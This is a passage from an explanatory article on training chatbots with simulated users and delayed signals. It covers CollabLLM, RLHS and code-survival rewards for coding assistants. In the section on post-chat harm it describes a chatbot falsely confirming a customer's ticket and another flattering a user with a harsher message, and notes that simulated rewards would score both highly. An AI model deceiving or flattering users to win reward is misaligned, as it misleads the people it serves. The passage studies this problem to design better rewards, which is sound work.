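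Personal advice is even harder to simulate because it has no source of facts independent of the chat, as a shop does with its product table. If the woman in the first section asked for help with her message, a simulator would need information about her brother, and the only source would be what she had told the chatbot. By the second or third message, the chatbot's replies might have influenced her account. The company could avoid that influence by giving the simulator only her first message to the chatbot, but the simulator would then have very little information about the quarrel.

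A simulator built on the chatbot's own model may also make the same mistakes. If the model overestimates how often angry messages resolve arguments, the chatbot may write one and the simulator may predict that the brother who receives it will apologise. Liang and colleagues suggest that simulations will need to adapt to complicated situations and individual users. So far, they have tested theirs only with small models and on choices where someone had listed the right answers in advance.

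### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Other researchers simulate only what happens before the user leaves. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot by rewarding each reply for its simulated effect on the turns that follow. For every candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times. The method scores each continuation on task performance, efficiency and engagement, and the average score becomes the reply's reward.

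Simulating the rest of the conversation can reward a reply that looks worse at first. Someone who asks for an article about optimism may initially prefer an instant draft to a question about its intended readers. If the draft then needs four rounds of corrections, the question will score higher in the simulation. In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

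Simulating the rest of the conversation would do much less about harm that appears after the chat. A simulated customer whose chatbot falsely confirms her ticket would thank it and leave, so every continuation would score well. A simulated version of the woman would ask for a harsher last line and be delighted with it. RLHS covers the period after the conversation, when these harms occur, but it has to simulate the world as well as the user. A company could combine the two by letting the simulated conversation finish and then simulating what the user does next.

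### Does code that survives make a better reward?

Coding assistants are a rare case in which a company can compare an early signal with a later one on the same item. A programmer accepts or rejects a code suggestion within seconds, and the company can check later whether accepted code is still there. Assistants can rank differently on the two signals. If programmers accept 40% of one assistant's suggestions and keep half of those, 20 in every 100 survive. If they accept 30% of another's and keep 80% of those, 24 survive.

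*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared records of how programmers used GitHub's assistant, Copilot, with their answers to a survey about their productivity. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted was more closely related to how productive they felt than was the later signal, whether the accepted code remained in place.

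One possible reason is that a suggestion can help even if much of it is later changed, as when a programmer accepts a rough version to save typing and then rewrites half of it. Programmers also judge their own productivity while using the tool, so that judgment may share the weaknesses of other immediate ones. The longest wait in the study was ten minutes, too short to discover most faults. The result shows that a later signal isn't automatically more informative, but it doesn't show that acceptance is the better guide to whether the code works.

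In training Composer, Cursor already uses whether suggested code survives, which is a more demanding test than whether the user accepts it. But bad code can survive because nobody has looked at it again, and good code disappears when a company cancels a feature. A stronger signal would be whether somebody later had to fix a bug in the suggested lines. Software teams usually keep a dated record of every change to every line, so a coding company with access to that record could match a fix made in March to a suggestion from January.
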